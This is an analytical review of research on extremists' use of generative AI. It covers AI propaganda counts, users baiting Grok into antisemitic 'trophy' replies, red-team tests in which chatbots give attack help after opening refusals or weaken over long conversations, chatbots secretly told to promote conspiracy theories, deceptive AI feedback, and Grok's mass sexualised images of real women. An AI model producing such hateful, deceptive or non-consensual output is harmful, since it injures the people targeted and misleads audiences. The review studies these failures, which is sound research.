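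Jihadists disagree about how their supporters should use AI. According to ISD, some groups have called using it "an obligation" but asked supporters to do so responsibly. Younger supporters ignore this guidance. They also ignore the objection to human faces, putting preachers and fighters into dance videos and football crowds. 404 Media's *The Islamic State Is Using AI to Resurrect Dead Leaders* reports on another use that is hard to reconcile with a ban on faces. The rule therefore seems to describe the habits of the more traditional propagandists, not of all supporters.

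On the British far right, complaints about Grok are political. In May 2025 the leader of Britain First, an anti-Muslim group, posted repeatedly that Grok leaned left. Later that month Grok refused to write an article encouraging people to support Tommy Robinson, and the team that runs his account asked Musk what had happened to it. In the replies that Sibley and Bowes read, followers called Grok "woke" or claimed that Jews owned it. Some wanted to boycott Musk and Tesla, and some said they had stopped using Grok. Tay's Law reflects the same suspicion.

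Sibley and Bowes think this distrust could reduce the far right's use of Grok. But the distrust may only change which tool people choose, since some of the followers who complained considered ChatGPT less biased. Britain First had used AI pictures to advertise a rally that February and had posted more AI content than any of the other six.

Other extremists reject AI altogether. GNET warned in November 2026 that hostility to technology, including AI, was spreading online and might lead to violence. It added that much of this hostility comes from legitimate complaints about technology's effects on society.

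Contempt for AI pictures as lazy or ugly is harder to find in this research, although the scarcity theory predicts it. The criticism in the /pol/ music threads was mostly friendly advice on making better songs. But these researchers looked for people who make and share AI content, so their samples would rarely include someone who despises it and draws memes by hand.

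## Counting: how much there is and how far it travels

Only a few studies measure how much of what extremists post is AI-made. In two of them, the share was about 1% for some British far-right accounts and 7% for a German far-right party. Nobody has published a comparable figure for a chan board. Most AI posts seem to reach very few people, but a handful reach millions.

Each percentage here depends on which images were counted. "Thirty per cent antisemitic" could describe all the images on a board, only the AI images, or only the AI images that people reposted, and the antisemitic share could differ greatly between these groups.

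### Sixty-six images

Gaba and De Cristofaro report that 28.8% of the AI images they studied were antisemitic, 28.8% contained racist elements and 9.1% used Nazi imagery. More than 800 of the images came from the X account that reposts /pol/ material, so whoever runs that account had already chosen most of the sample. Only about 100 came from /pol/ itself, in threads devoted to AI memes, although the paper's abstract describes 900 images gathered from /pol/.

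The researchers then ran the images through a detector, a program that estimates how likely an image is to be AI-generated. They kept the 100 images that scored above 0.85 out of 1 and analysed 66 distinct ones, so 28.8% is 19 images and 9.1% is six.

With only 66 pictures, chance alone could change the results a lot. Even if the pictures were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 41% for the antisemitic share and from about 4% to 18% for the Nazi share. These intervals don't account for the choices of the person running the X account, who may have picked the most shocking images or avoided the worst ones for fear of a ban.

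The detector also adds uncertainty to the count. A simpler tool that the researchers tried first mistook screenshots for AI images. A strict cut-off reduces such mistakes but also excludes AI images that the detector scores below that cut-off.

Of the 900 images, 100 (11%) passed the detector, but that percentage can't be applied to /pol/ as a whole because the images came from a reposting account and from threads about AI, neither of which resembles the whole board. The study is useful for showing what kinds of AI picture circulate around /pol/, but not how many there are.

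### Collections that contain only AI content

Hiller and Maristany de las Casas (2025) collected 883 posts with AI content from 92 accounts between April 2023 and November 2024 for *Generative AI and the German Far Right*, published by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue. Many came from Alternative für Deutschland (AfD), a far-right party with seats in the German parliament. Of the 883 posts, 102 (about 12%) were AI music videos.

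That 12% depends heavily on how the researchers collected the posts. They searched by hand and aimed for about 200 posts from each of five platforms, but found only 85 on YouTube, where far-right music channels make heavy use of AI. A different target for each platform would have produced a different share of music. The AfD's share of the collection also depends on the method, because the researchers started from a list of the party's accounts. The study's most useful figure for volume is that AfD accounts published more than 50 posts with AI content in October 2024. The true number was probably higher, since the researchers found AI content increasingly hard to recognise.

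For a narrower study, *AI-Generated Antisemitism*, the non-profit CyberWell, which tracks antisemitism online, verified 307 AI-made antisemitic posts on five large platforms between January 2025 and February 2026. The posts had more than 30 million views, an average of about 99,000 each. Analysts are more likely to come across popular posts than obscure ones, so the average for all AI-made antisemitic posts must be much lower.

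All but about five of the 307 posts date from June 2025 or later. CyberWell interprets this as a sharp rise that began around the war between Israel and Iran that month, when an AI song celebrating attacks on Tel Aviv spread across the platforms. The growth is probably real, because CyberWell had been monitoring AI content regularly since late 2023 and had seen only scattered examples. Its size is less certain, because CyberWell searches partly by keyword, and analysts can only search for a new song or slogan once they have noticed it.

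Platforms removed 63.5% of the posts, but this overall rate depends on how many came from each platform, since TikTok removed 88.2% and X only 20%. CyberWell warns that its collection has fewer X posts and more violent content than usual, and platforms remove violent content more readily. Removals can also come too late. Some posts that glorified violence collected hundreds of thousands or even millions of views before platforms removed them.

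CyberWell also found that calls for violence against Jews, or justifications of it, were more than twice as common in this collection as in its general 2025 collection of antisemitic posts. AI may make violent scenes easier to produce, or violent AI videos may be easier for analysts to find. It is hard to tell without a random sample of each kind of post.

### Counting everything an account posts

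Measuring how common AI posts are requires knowing the total number of posts. According to Democracy Reporting International, a pro-democracy organisation, about 7% of posts by AfD party accounts on Facebook and Instagram during the 2025 German election contained AI content, more than for any other party. That is about five times the 1.3% that Sibley and Bowes found for British far-right accounts on X early the same year. Money may explain some of the gap, since a newspaper investigation cited by Hiller and Maristany de las Casas found that the AfD often used a media agency to produce its AI content.

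*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest count and covers ordinary users as well as parties. The researchers ran a deepfake detector over images from 187,778 posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit, and it flagged 5.9% of the election-related images. It flagged 9.2% of those from right-leaning accounts and 3.9% of those from left-leaning ones. The flagged images from right-leaning accounts were also more often defamatory or conspiratorial. However, right-leaning is a much broader category than far-right, let alone extremist.

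When AI images are rare, a detector's false alarms can outnumber the AI images it catches. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 images are AI-made. A detector that catches 18 of them but wrongly flags 3% of the other 980 will report about 47 AI images, more than double the true figure, and about 29 of those will not be AI-made. Livernoche and colleagues describe their detector as highly accurate. False alarms should also affect left and right about equally, so the gap between the two percentages is probably more reliable than either one.

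Researchers can't rely on labels to count AI content, because hardly anyone uses them. Only 4% of the German far-right posts carried one. The University of Amsterdam's *New CampAIgn Tracker reveals 90% of AI election content has no label* (2026) describes monitoring of 30 Dutch municipalities before local elections, which flagged 192 posts in ten days. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) reviewed 505 images on X that a detector had flagged in American campaigns, and found no disclosure on any of them. It also searched for payments to AI companies, and found only four candidates who had paid for tools that can make images or graphics. Many image generators are free, so spending records would miss most of their use.

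All these counts cover parties, candidates and public accounts, which have reputations to protect. Anonymous users have less reason to hold back, so the AI share on a chan board could well be higher. It could also be lower if regulars despise AI pictures, as the scarcity theory predicts.

### What people ask Grok

Three research teams have published large collections of Grok's public conversations on X. Unlike screenshots on a chan board, the collections include dull replies, so they show how rare offensive replies are in ordinary use. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) sorts requests by purpose. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) uses software to look for abusive replies. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues) studies the social roles Grok plays.

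| Study | Period in 2025 | Size | Closest measure of provocation or abuse | Audience for a reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bobek and colleagues | 7 March to 28 May | 169,137 requests and replies | 0.4% of requests were harassment | Median of 44 views |
| Migliarini and colleagues | March to early October | 182,707 threads | 0.09% of replies flagged as toxic | 8% fewer likes than human replies in the same thread |
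| Mei and colleagues | 15 August to 17 November | 41,735 interactions | 13.5% involved debating with Grok | Median of 20 views after 48 hours |

Most people use Grok for ordinary things. In the autumn sample, 51% of interactions involved looking for information and about 22% involved checking facts. More than three-quarters of the users in the spring sample asked Grok only one question.

None of the measures in the table counts attempts to make Grok produce extremist material. The harassment category covers requests such as mocking another user. A question like the one Grok answered in July by naming Hitler might have been classified as a request for information or a debate. Bobek and colleagues used a language model to assign the categories. Two research assistants checked 500 of its decisions and agreed with it fairly well on average, but even occasional mistakes can distort a category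 as small as 0.4%.

Migliarini and colleagues come closest to describing how users provoke abusive replies. Their software flagged 366 replies, and three people read all of them. Grok was seldom abusive unprompted. Usually a user had asked it to play a character, or had sworn at it and Grok swore back. One flagged reply was a sympathetic message about floods in Nepal, which a user had asked Grok to translate with curse words in the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg. Grok's swearing back at users fits xAI's explanation that an instruction to reflect the tone of earlier posts caused the July incident.

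The researchers also kept some failed attempts, which trophy hunters rarely do. One user insulted Grok and asked how a cartoon mermaid would handle "jewish subversion" in her kingdom. Grok gave a cheerful answer about friendship and said the phrase had no place in the show. When users baited it in other ways, Grok usually changed the subject without refusing outright.

The software found no "identity attacks", meaning abuse aimed at a group such as Jews. The period included 8 July, when Grok was praising Hitler, so the zero reflects the method's limits more than Grok's behaviour. Migliarini and colleagues call their toxicity rate a lower bound, because X may have removed the worst posts before the researchers could collect them. Software that looks for abusive language would also struggle with "every damn time", which contains no abusive word.

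Sampling is another reason, because the team collected only about 150 conversations for every six hours that July, half its usual number. Mei and colleagues counted an average of about 13,000 Grok replies an hour between August and November. If July was similar, the 100 neo-Nazi tropes an hour that members of Congress reported would have been under 1% of Grok's replies. (July may have had fewer replies, which would make the share higher, since xAI did not open the feature to all users until August.) A sample of 150 conversations could easily have missed all the tropes, even if nobody had deleted anything.

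At 13,000 replies an hour, even 0.09% comes to about 280 flagged replies a day. Most would be swearing or crude jokes, but someone looking for an offensive reply to share needs only one good screenshot.

The low view counts also don't measure how far a trophy spreads. Half of Grok's replies in the autumn sample had 20 views or fewer after two days, but a screenshot on someone else's account has its own audience, which none of these studies measured. All three studies end before Grok's wave of sexualised images of real people.

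Mei and colleagues did find traces of the belief behind Tay's Law. When Grok would not entertain certain views, often antisemitic ones, some users accused X of censoring it. Others called Grok a mouthpiece for the left or the mainstream media, usually after it disputed a conspiracy theory.

### From fringe boards to large audiences

Gaba and De Cristofaro cite a 2018 study by Zannettou and colleagues that tracked memes across fringe and mainstream platforms, well before people could make memes with an image generator. The study identified /pol/ as a key source of memes, many of them racist or conspiratorial, that later caught on outside the board.

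Researchers can estimate this kind of influence from the timing of posts. They start by giving each picture a short code that barely changes if someone resizes or recolours it, so that a computer can find copies on different sites. They can then fit a statistical model called a Hawkes process. It assumes that each site has a background rate at which a picture appears, and that every new post of the picture temporarily raises the rate on all the sites:

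rate on X now = background rate on X + the fading effects of earlier posts on /pol/, X and other sites

Fitting the model to the dates gives a weight for each pair of sites. In an invented example, if the weight from /pol/ to X were 0.02, 1,000 posts on /pol/ would account for about 20 on X. This method is better than checking which site had the picture first, because it allows for pictures that would have appeared on X anyway.

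The model can still identify the wrong site as the source. If a private Telegram channel supplied both /pol/ and another site, and /pol/ users posted first, /pol/ would be identified as the source. The route of the Taylor Swift images is uncertain for much the same reason. Image generators also make spread harder to track, because someone who likes a picture can generate a new version from a similar description instead of copying it, and software that looks for copies may not match the two.

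For AI images, most of the evidence consists of individual successes. Koblentz-Stenzler and Klempner describe four cases from the winter of 2023–24:

- **Mock film posters.** A YouTuber who makes prank videos printed offensive AI posters from 4chan and put them up in public places. Four TikTok clips of the prank had 13.4 million views between them, and the YouTube videos had over 800,000. Another poster, which mocked a woman whom Hamas had held hostage, had 4.7 million views on one influencer's X account.
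- **The Houthis.** On 15 December 2023, a 4chan user posted an AI picture that praised attacks on ships by the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. A week later users were celebrating hundreds of thousands of views, and in January the influencer who had shared the hostage poster posted this picture too, for another 1.2 million.
- **A synagogue tunnel.** In January 2024, news broke of a tunnel under a synagogue in Brooklyn. Within hours, far-right users were making AI pictures that fed a conspiracy theory about child trafficking. They organised threads and Telegram channels to spread them.
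- **A fire extinguisher.** After a far-right Polish politician put out Hanukkah candles in parliament, a 4chan user made a picture of a Lego set based on the scene. A reverse image search found hundreds of copies, some of them on LinkedIn.

The view counts add up to about 20 million. Koblentz-Stenzler and Klempner write that the cases exposed "at least tens of millions" to dangerous narratives, but one person can account for several views, so 20 million views means fewer than 20 million people. Nearly all of the views came through the prankster and the influencer, who has 2.4 million followers on X. Users had copied a tutorial on making and spreading such images onto 4chan boards at least 500 times, but the reach in these cases depended mostly on somebody with a large audience picking up the picture.

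It is also unclear how much of the pictures' origin or message reached the people who saw them. Someone who shared the Houthi picture out of anger about the war in Gaza may not have known that it came from 4chan, and many TikTok viewers were watching a prank. Koblentz-Stenzler and Klempner argue that such jokes make antisemitism seem normal, which would fit the repetition theory, but view counts don't measure that effect.

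The HEIO Consortium's *Hybrid Election Integrity Observatory* (2026) monitored the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025 and reported a surge of AI-generated content. EUobserver singles out a Facebook page whose AI content attacked minorities, immigrants and opponents of the far-right Party for Freedom. The page had 74 million views between June and October, about four for every person in the Netherlands, so many people must have seen it repeatedly. It is one of the better real-world examples of the repeated exposure that worries researchers.

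On Facebook, the median political post with AI content had about 23 times the engagement of the median post without it, but on TikTok the posts without AI did better. The Facebook difference may be due to who was posting, since a few pages with many followers could have made most of the AI posts.

### Measurements still missing

The most obvious gap is the lack of a random sample of images from /pol/ or a similar board, with human checks on the detector's mistakes. Researchers would need about 900 AI images from a board to estimate the antisemitic share of them to within three percentage points. Gaba and De Cristofaro started with that many images, but most were not AI-made and the sample was not random. Repeating this sampling each year would help test the repetition theory by showing whether AI has raised the hateful share of what users see or has only replaced older memes.

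Nobody has published a count that separates outputs posted as trophies from those posted as propaganda. A picture alone seldom shows why somebody posted it, so researchers would also have to save the surrounding thread, including any boasts about which company's safeguards had failed.

To measure spread, researchers could pick several hundred AI images at random on the day they appear on a board and follow them for a few months. Most would probably not spread. The share that reached a mainstream platform would show how unusual the four successes from 2023–24 were, and the failures might show whether anything besides a famous reposter affects how far an image spreads.

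Other figures require data that only companies have. AI developers could count how many requests their safeguards refused for each one that got through, and how many users made those requests. Social networks could count people instead of views, and check whether the same few thousand accounts see most of this material or whether it regularly reaches people who never looked for it.

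## Experiments: what models will produce and what it does to audiences

Counts of posts leave out failed attempts, so they cannot show how readily a model generates extremist material. They also cannot show how the material affects the people who see it. Researchers have run experiments on models to study the first question and on people to study the second. The two kinds of result are easy to confuse, but a test in which a chatbot gives a vile answer does not show that the answer would change anyone's mind.

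### What image generators remove and keep

For *Re-generating hate*, Crichton and Torres (2026) collected extremist images from Telegram and X, turned them into written descriptions, and had commercial image generators make new pictures from these. Their examples came from the Dublin riots of 2023 and the unrest that began in Southport, England, in 2024. The generators often removed the most explicit signs of extremism but kept the underlying bias or expressed it in another way.

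In an invented example, the original picture shows a mob carrying flags with a Nazi symbol. The new version drops the symbol and shows handsome white men defending a street from shadowy strangers, but a viewer could take the same message from both. If generators often do this, it would help explain why so much of the AI propaganda that researchers find looks harmless.

Crichton and Torres argue that the bias comes from the commercial models, whose visual tendencies suit far-right taste. Some of it could also come from the written descriptions. If a description mentions handsome defenders and shadowy strangers, a generator that draws them is reproducing bias already in the text. Giving the generators neutral descriptions of the same events would show how much bias they add themselves.

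### Ordinary questions to chatbots

In March 2025 the Anti-Defamation League reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama all reflected bias against Jews and Israel. Llama, Meta's open-weight model, scored worst. Meta objected that the test "simply does not reflect how AI tools are generally used", because people usually ask open-ended questions rather than make the tools choose from a list of answers (Guarino, 2025, *AI chatbots are creating more hateful online content*). The league had also tested the version of Llama that developers build on, not Meta AI, the company's public chatbot.

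ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) covered more kinds of use than the league's previous test. It drew on more than 25,000 chats from August to October 2025, which included survey questions, open-ended questions, longer conversations, document summaries, and image interpretation. On average, the six models did best on the survey questions and worst on the summaries. Meta was therefore right that the format matters, but survey questions seem to make models look better than they are. Llama could be an exception, since these averages cover all six models.

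According to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk's Grok just ranked worst among AI chatbots*, Claude scored 80 out of 100 and Grok 21. Gizmodo's *The CEO of the ADL Said Elon Musk Was the Henry Ford* explains that a model earned points for detecting harmful or false theories and educating the user about them, so Grok's score does not mean that 79% of its replies were hateful. A model could lose points for accurately summarising an antisemitic document without comment, even if the user only wanted to know what was in it. The score also covers anti-Zionism, which Gizmodo points out is different from antisemitism. The models tested included GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, which now have successors.

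An older test suggests that chatbots have stronger safeguards on some subjects than on others. In late 2024, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (*Just Asking Questions*, 2026) posed as casually curious users and asked seven chatbots scripted questions about nine conspiracy theories. The safeguards seemed to concentrate on national traumas, such as 9/11, and on keeping the products from looking racist. The answers alone can't show whether companies were protecting their reputations or had judged that racist theories do the most harm.

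### Longer conversations

Someone drifting towards extremism may talk to a chatbot for weeks. *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026) tested ten chatbots in conversations of up to ten turns. Two analysts played users who were curious about antisemitic, misogynist or anti-migrant ideas, already believed them, or wanted to act on them. Both started from the same messages and then adapted to each chatbot's replies, without trying to defeat its safeguards. They scored 1,800 replies for risk from 1 to 5.

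Each chatbot gave 180 replies. About one in 30 replies from the nine mainstream chatbots was high risk, or about 54 in total, compared with 162 from Arya, a chatbot from Gab. Arya therefore produced about three-quarters of all the high-risk replies. Dukić and colleagues conclude that a chatbot's design probably matters more than what users ask. Arya's replies would make poor trophies, though, because Gab's founder promotes AI without the usual restrictions, so getting one doesn't mean outwitting the company.

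High-risk replies were more likely to reinforce a harmful belief than to incite violence, and the most common problem was endorsing a conspiracy theory. Companion chatbots did worse than general-purpose ones, partly because they more often offered emotional support without questioning the user's beliefs.

The mainstream chatbots' average risk score rose from 1.6 at the start of a conversation to 2.1 at the end. Dukić and colleagues suggest that safeguards may weaken as a conversation continues. But the analysts had instructions to probe harder when a chatbot accepted a harmful idea, so the scores may have risen because the later questions were more difficult.

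Windeler and Rice, in *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, describe a test that the Christchurch Call Foundation is developing with Digital Public Square. Software plays a user vulnerable to radicalisation and talks to a chatbot. A panel that includes people who work with former extremists checks that the simulated users are realistic. Human experts and an AI system then score each conversation as a whole, with the experts' scores as the standard. Scoring whole conversations could catch a chatbot whose replies are each mild but together encourage someone to go further. The two organisations planned to publish results later in 2026.

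### Users who want the model to fail

ADL designed its 2026 test to reflect how average users behave, but people who collect offensive outputs as trophies are trying to make a model fail. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several leading models earned good safety ratings in normal use, but every model tested did worse under deliberate attack.

Average scores also don't show the effect of repeated attempts. At the rate Dukić and colleagues found, a user who collected 100 independent replies would have about a 97% chance of getting at least one high-risk reply. Most high-risk replies would be too dull to share, so a more useful measure for studying trophies would be the number of attempts needed to get an output that a hostile community would want to keep.

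Some models will help with extreme requests without special effort by the user. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation and child sexual abuse. Recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request.

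Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) tested whether models would help with an attack by putting nearly 2,500 questions to 27 of them. About a third of the replies gave a would-be attacker useful help beyond what a web search easily finds. The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15% they began with a refusal and then supplied the content anyway, so software that checked only for an opening refusal would have counted those replies as safe.

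*Guardrails Under Test*, which describes the same test in more detail, reports that 23 of the 27 models were open-weight. Two of those were altered versions with their safeguards removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The overall average therefore isn't a good guide to what a typical chatbot user would get. Compliance also varied between 17% and 42% depending on the user's stated purpose, even when the technical content of the requests was identical.

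Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a minimum because it asked each question once, in English, and covered only 26 of about 150 kinds of misuse. The test was not about offensive pictures or slogans, and a model that refuses every request for help with a bomb could still write a racist song, so the results can't be used to rank models by how easily they produce the offensive outputs that extremists collect.

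### What seeing hateful material does

Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media*, combined 55 studies published between 1996 and 2021. These predate today's AI tools, but people may react to a hateful picture in much the same way whoever or whatever made it. To compare studies that used different questionnaires, the researchers converted the results to a common scale:

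effect size = (average score of people who saw the material − average score of people who did not) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how much people's scores vary. An effect size of 0 means the material made no difference on average. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect size of 0.4 means that a randomly chosen person who saw the material has about a 61% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen one who did not.

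In eight experiments, hateful material made attitudes towards the targeted groups more negative, with an average effect of 0.41. The 95% confidence interval runs from just above 0 to 0.82, so the true effect could be negligible or large. In nine experiments on negative stereotypes, the average effect was 0.28, but the confidence interval includes zero. Support for political violence did not increase, which fits McCauley and Moskalenko's point that many people hold radical opinions without endorsing violence.

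Seeing hateful comments led people to write more of them, with an effect of 0.51, though only two studies measured this. People showed no increase in shock or disgust at hateful content. Madriaza and colleagues think this may explain why such material spreads so easily, since people are more willing to share something that does not offend them.

The largest of the main effects was on depressive symptoms. In two experiments, people who saw hateful material developed more of these symptoms, with an effect of 1.1. Two experiments are limited evidence, but the result suggests that hateful material can harm people without converting them.

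These averages combine different kinds of hateful material, so they cannot show whether a joke works better than a plain insult. A direct test would show one group a hateful claim as a meme and another group the same claim as a serious statement. It should measure how willing people are to object as well as what they believe, because according to the humour theory, jokes work partly by making objections look foolish.

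### Seeing extremist material once, and seeing it often

Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd (2022), in *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?*, reviewed research on radicalisation itself. They separated support for radical violence, or willingness to use it, from involvement in it. The only four experiments they found gave an average effect of 0.08 for seeing radicalising material once. On the same assumption as before, someone who saw the material would have about a 52% chance of scoring higher than someone who did not. The interval, from −0.03 to 0.19, includes zero. The effect for people with aggressive personalities was 0.13, hardly different from the average.

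The other 49 studies were observational, so researchers measured people's habits and views without changing what they saw. Coming across radical content online had a correlation of 0.24 with radical beliefs and 0.23 with radical behaviour. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) Actively engaging with such content had a correlation of 0.28 with radical behaviour. These correlations are modest, but Wolfowicz and colleagues found them large relative to those of other known risk factors for radical behaviour.

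A correlation of 0.24 corresponds to an effect size of about 0.49, roughly six times the effect measured in the experiments. Long exposure may have an effect that a single exposure does not, or people with radical beliefs may seek the material out. Most of the studies questioned people only once, so they cannot show whether the beliefs or the viewing came first. Wolfowicz and colleagues judged most of the research to be of low quality.

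According to Madriaza and colleagues, an earlier review by Hassan and colleagues similarly found that violent radical material online is linked to extremist beliefs and possibly to a higher risk of violent behaviour. Here too, the link may not be causal.

### Chatbots that argue for conspiracy theories

There are much better experiments on what happens when a chatbot tries to persuade someone. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with a chatbot that had secret instructions to argue either for or against the theory, and rated their belief again.

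| Model | Average change when it argued for the theory | Average change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |

GPT-4o was about as good at increasing belief in the theories as at reducing it, and its normal safeguards made almost no difference. Telling it to be accurate cut the increase in belief by about two-thirds. In about 15% of the conversations with that instruction, it did not argue for the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. A newer model, GPT-5.2, mostly did the same without being told to be accurate. When the researchers told it to promote a theory, participants' belief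 fell by 14 points on average.

Claude Opus 4.6 argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations in which it was instructed to, although Kowal and colleagues had found that Anthropic's recent models almost never complied on extreme subjects. The two studies may have used different versions or instructions. Still, safeguards that stop a chatbot from promoting terrorism evidently do not always stop it from promoting a conspiracy theory, which is a weakness if conspiracy theories lead some people towards extremism.

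Costello and colleagues illustrate their work with a participant whose belief in a theory about chemicals sprayed from aircraft rose from 49 to 99, then fell to 10 after a correction. The example shows how persuasion can happen, but a change that large was unusual. In the first experiment, only 7% of people moved 40 points or more towards the theory the chatbot was promoting.

People were also more cautious about spreading a theory than about believing it. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a social media post before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. After Claude or Grok argued for a theory, the proportion of people willing to share a post supporting it rose by about nine percentage points, which could be due to chance. When chatbots argued against a theory, that proportion fell by 24 points. The posts were only an exercise because the researchers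 did not want to spread false claims.

These results apply far more to a chatbot such as Arya than to a screenshot shared as a trophy. In the first three experiments, a conversation contained about 35 claims on average, tailored to what the participant had said. Costello and colleagues attribute chatbots' persuasiveness mainly to this volume of apparent evidence. A screenshot of Grok naming Hitler contains no evidence, so if it persuades anyone, it must do so another way, perhaps because the viewer thinks a machine has no reason to lie.

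### Does it matter that a machine gave the answer?

People who believe in Tay's Law treat a hateful output as the machine's honest conclusion. Researchers could test whether the source has this effect by showing participants the same hateful claim, credited to a chatbot for some and to an anonymous person for others. No such experiment has turned up so far, though one may exist. There is better evidence about less inflammatory claims.

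*Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of research, describes an experiment by Teigen and colleagues in which people found an argument less persuasive when it was labeled as coming from an "AI expert" instead of a human one. On /pol/, however, an offensive AI output competes with posts from other anonymous users rather than with human experts, whom many people there distrust anyway.

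An AI's verdict can also make a false claim more believable. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), participants rated news headlines after receiving feedback from an AI system. With honest feedback, false headlines got an average belief rating of about 1.7 and true ones about 3.6. Deceptive feedback raised the false headlines to 2.4 and lowered the true ones to 2.7, so people could barely tell them apart. This setup is fairly close to a chatbot endorsing a false claim. But both kinds of feedback came from an AI, so the study does not show whether people would have trusted a person less.

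Changing the label is practical, but participants may not believe it. In *Same Feedback, Different Source* (2026), people learning to program received feedback credited to either an AI or a human teaching assistant. Of the 50 people told it came from a human, 23 did not believe it. Participants were much more likely to believe the AI label. An experiment on trophies would therefore have to make the anonymous person convincing, perhaps by imitating the layout of a real forum.

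Researchers could also show a third group how the user got the output, including the earlier refusals. If the screenshot persuades people only when they cannot see the failed attempts, much of its effect comes from users posting only the successful one. Researchers should ask separately whether participants believe the hateful claim and whether they think companies censor AI to hide the truth. A screenshot might leave someone's opinion of Jews unchanged but convince them that companies are hiding something, which could make the next screenshot more persuasive.

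The experiment would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect by the usual statistical standard, the number of people needed in each group is about 15.7 divided by the square of the effect size. If a screenshot had an effect of 0.08, as other radicalising material does when people see it once, each group would need about 2,450 people. Three groups would need 7,350, nearly twice as many as in Costello and colleagues' four experiments combined. Few people in a general sample would already believe in Tay's Law, so a study of believers would have to recruit them separately.

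### Why months in a hostile community are hard to study

Even a very good experiment with one screenshot would teach us little about the effect of spending months on a chan board. Suppose each hateful picture moves a viewer by 0.08 standard deviations. If the effects added up and never faded, 25 pictures would move a person by two standard deviations, enough to turn most visitors into extremists in one evening, which plainly doesn't happen. If every effect disappeared overnight, ten years of pictures would change nothing in the long run. The long-term effect could be almost anywhere between these extremes, and a half-hour experiment cannot show where.

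Someone who sees a racist meme in a survey also experiences very little of the praise, abuse and sense of belonging that, according to several of the theories, draw people into a board.

The people who stay on a board for months are also unusual from the start, because most of those who find the material repulsive leave quickly. An average effect near zero in the general population could hide a strong effect on those who stay.

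In the decisive experiment, researchers would randomly assign half of several thousand people with no extremist connections to spend a year in a hostile community, then compare the two groups. No responsible ethics committee would approve it, because if the theories are right, some participants would come to hate their neighbours, and one or two might attack somebody who never agreed to take part.

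Costello and colleagues' study shows the limits that careful researchers accept. The team chose people who were already unsure about a theory, and afterwards corrected every false claim the chatbot had made while promoting it. The corrections worked well, and in the first experiment people ended up about six points less convinced of the theory than when they started. But because the corrections came immediately, nobody can tell whether the false belief would have lasted a month without them.

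Researchers can justify reducing people's exposure more easily than increasing it. They could pay a random half of a board's regular users to stay away for a month, then compare their views with the other half's. The most committed users would probably refuse, and a month might be too short to undo years of reading. Repeated surveys of the same people could at least show whether extremist beliefs usually come before or after heavy use of a board.

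Accidental exposure offers another way to study the effect on audiences. X presumably has records of which accounts loaded Grok's antisemitic posts on 8 July 2025. It could find pairs of users with similar histories, only one of whom was online that evening, and compare what they posted and followed over the next few months. This would measure the effect of real outputs on a real audience without exposing anyone to anything new. However, it would not reveal users' private beliefs, and people who were online during the uproar might differ from the others in ways that the records miss.

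## Harm to the people depicted or named

Most of the evidence on harm to people depicted or named in AI outputs concerns non-consensual synthetic intimate imagery (NSII), sexualised AI images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent. Researchers have measured this abuse better than most extremist uses of AI, but they rarely know who asked for the images or why.

### Making, publishing and targeting in one reply

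Because Grok answers in public on X, a man who wants to humiliate a woman can ask it for a fake in a reply to a photograph she has posted. If Grok complies, the fake appears beneath her post, where she, her friends and her employer may see it. Fontana and colleagues describe this as combining production, distribution and targeting in a single act.

Some targets have complained directly to the chatbot. On 5 January 2026, one woman posted "Immediately delete this" about a sexualised image of herself, adding that she had not given permission. New York Times reporters Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found her post among the responses to a large number of such images in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

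### Millions of images in nine days

Grok's image editing became available to all users in December 2025. Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another of a SpaceX rocket with a woman's undressed body on top. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in the next nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before.

Three organisations estimated how many of the images from around that time were sexualised. They counted different things:

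| Source of the estimate | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% of 4.4 million, or 1.8 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) | Sexualised images of men, women or children | About 65% of a random sample of 20,000, or 3 million in total |
| AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) | People in minimal clothing | 53% of over 20,000 images; 81% of these people presented as women |

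The CCDH's total covers more than NSII. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* explains that the definition included anyone in underwear or swimwear and that the researchers did not look at the requests, so they could not tell an altered photograph of a real woman from a picture of someone who does not exist. The number of images that abused a real person must be lower than three million, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

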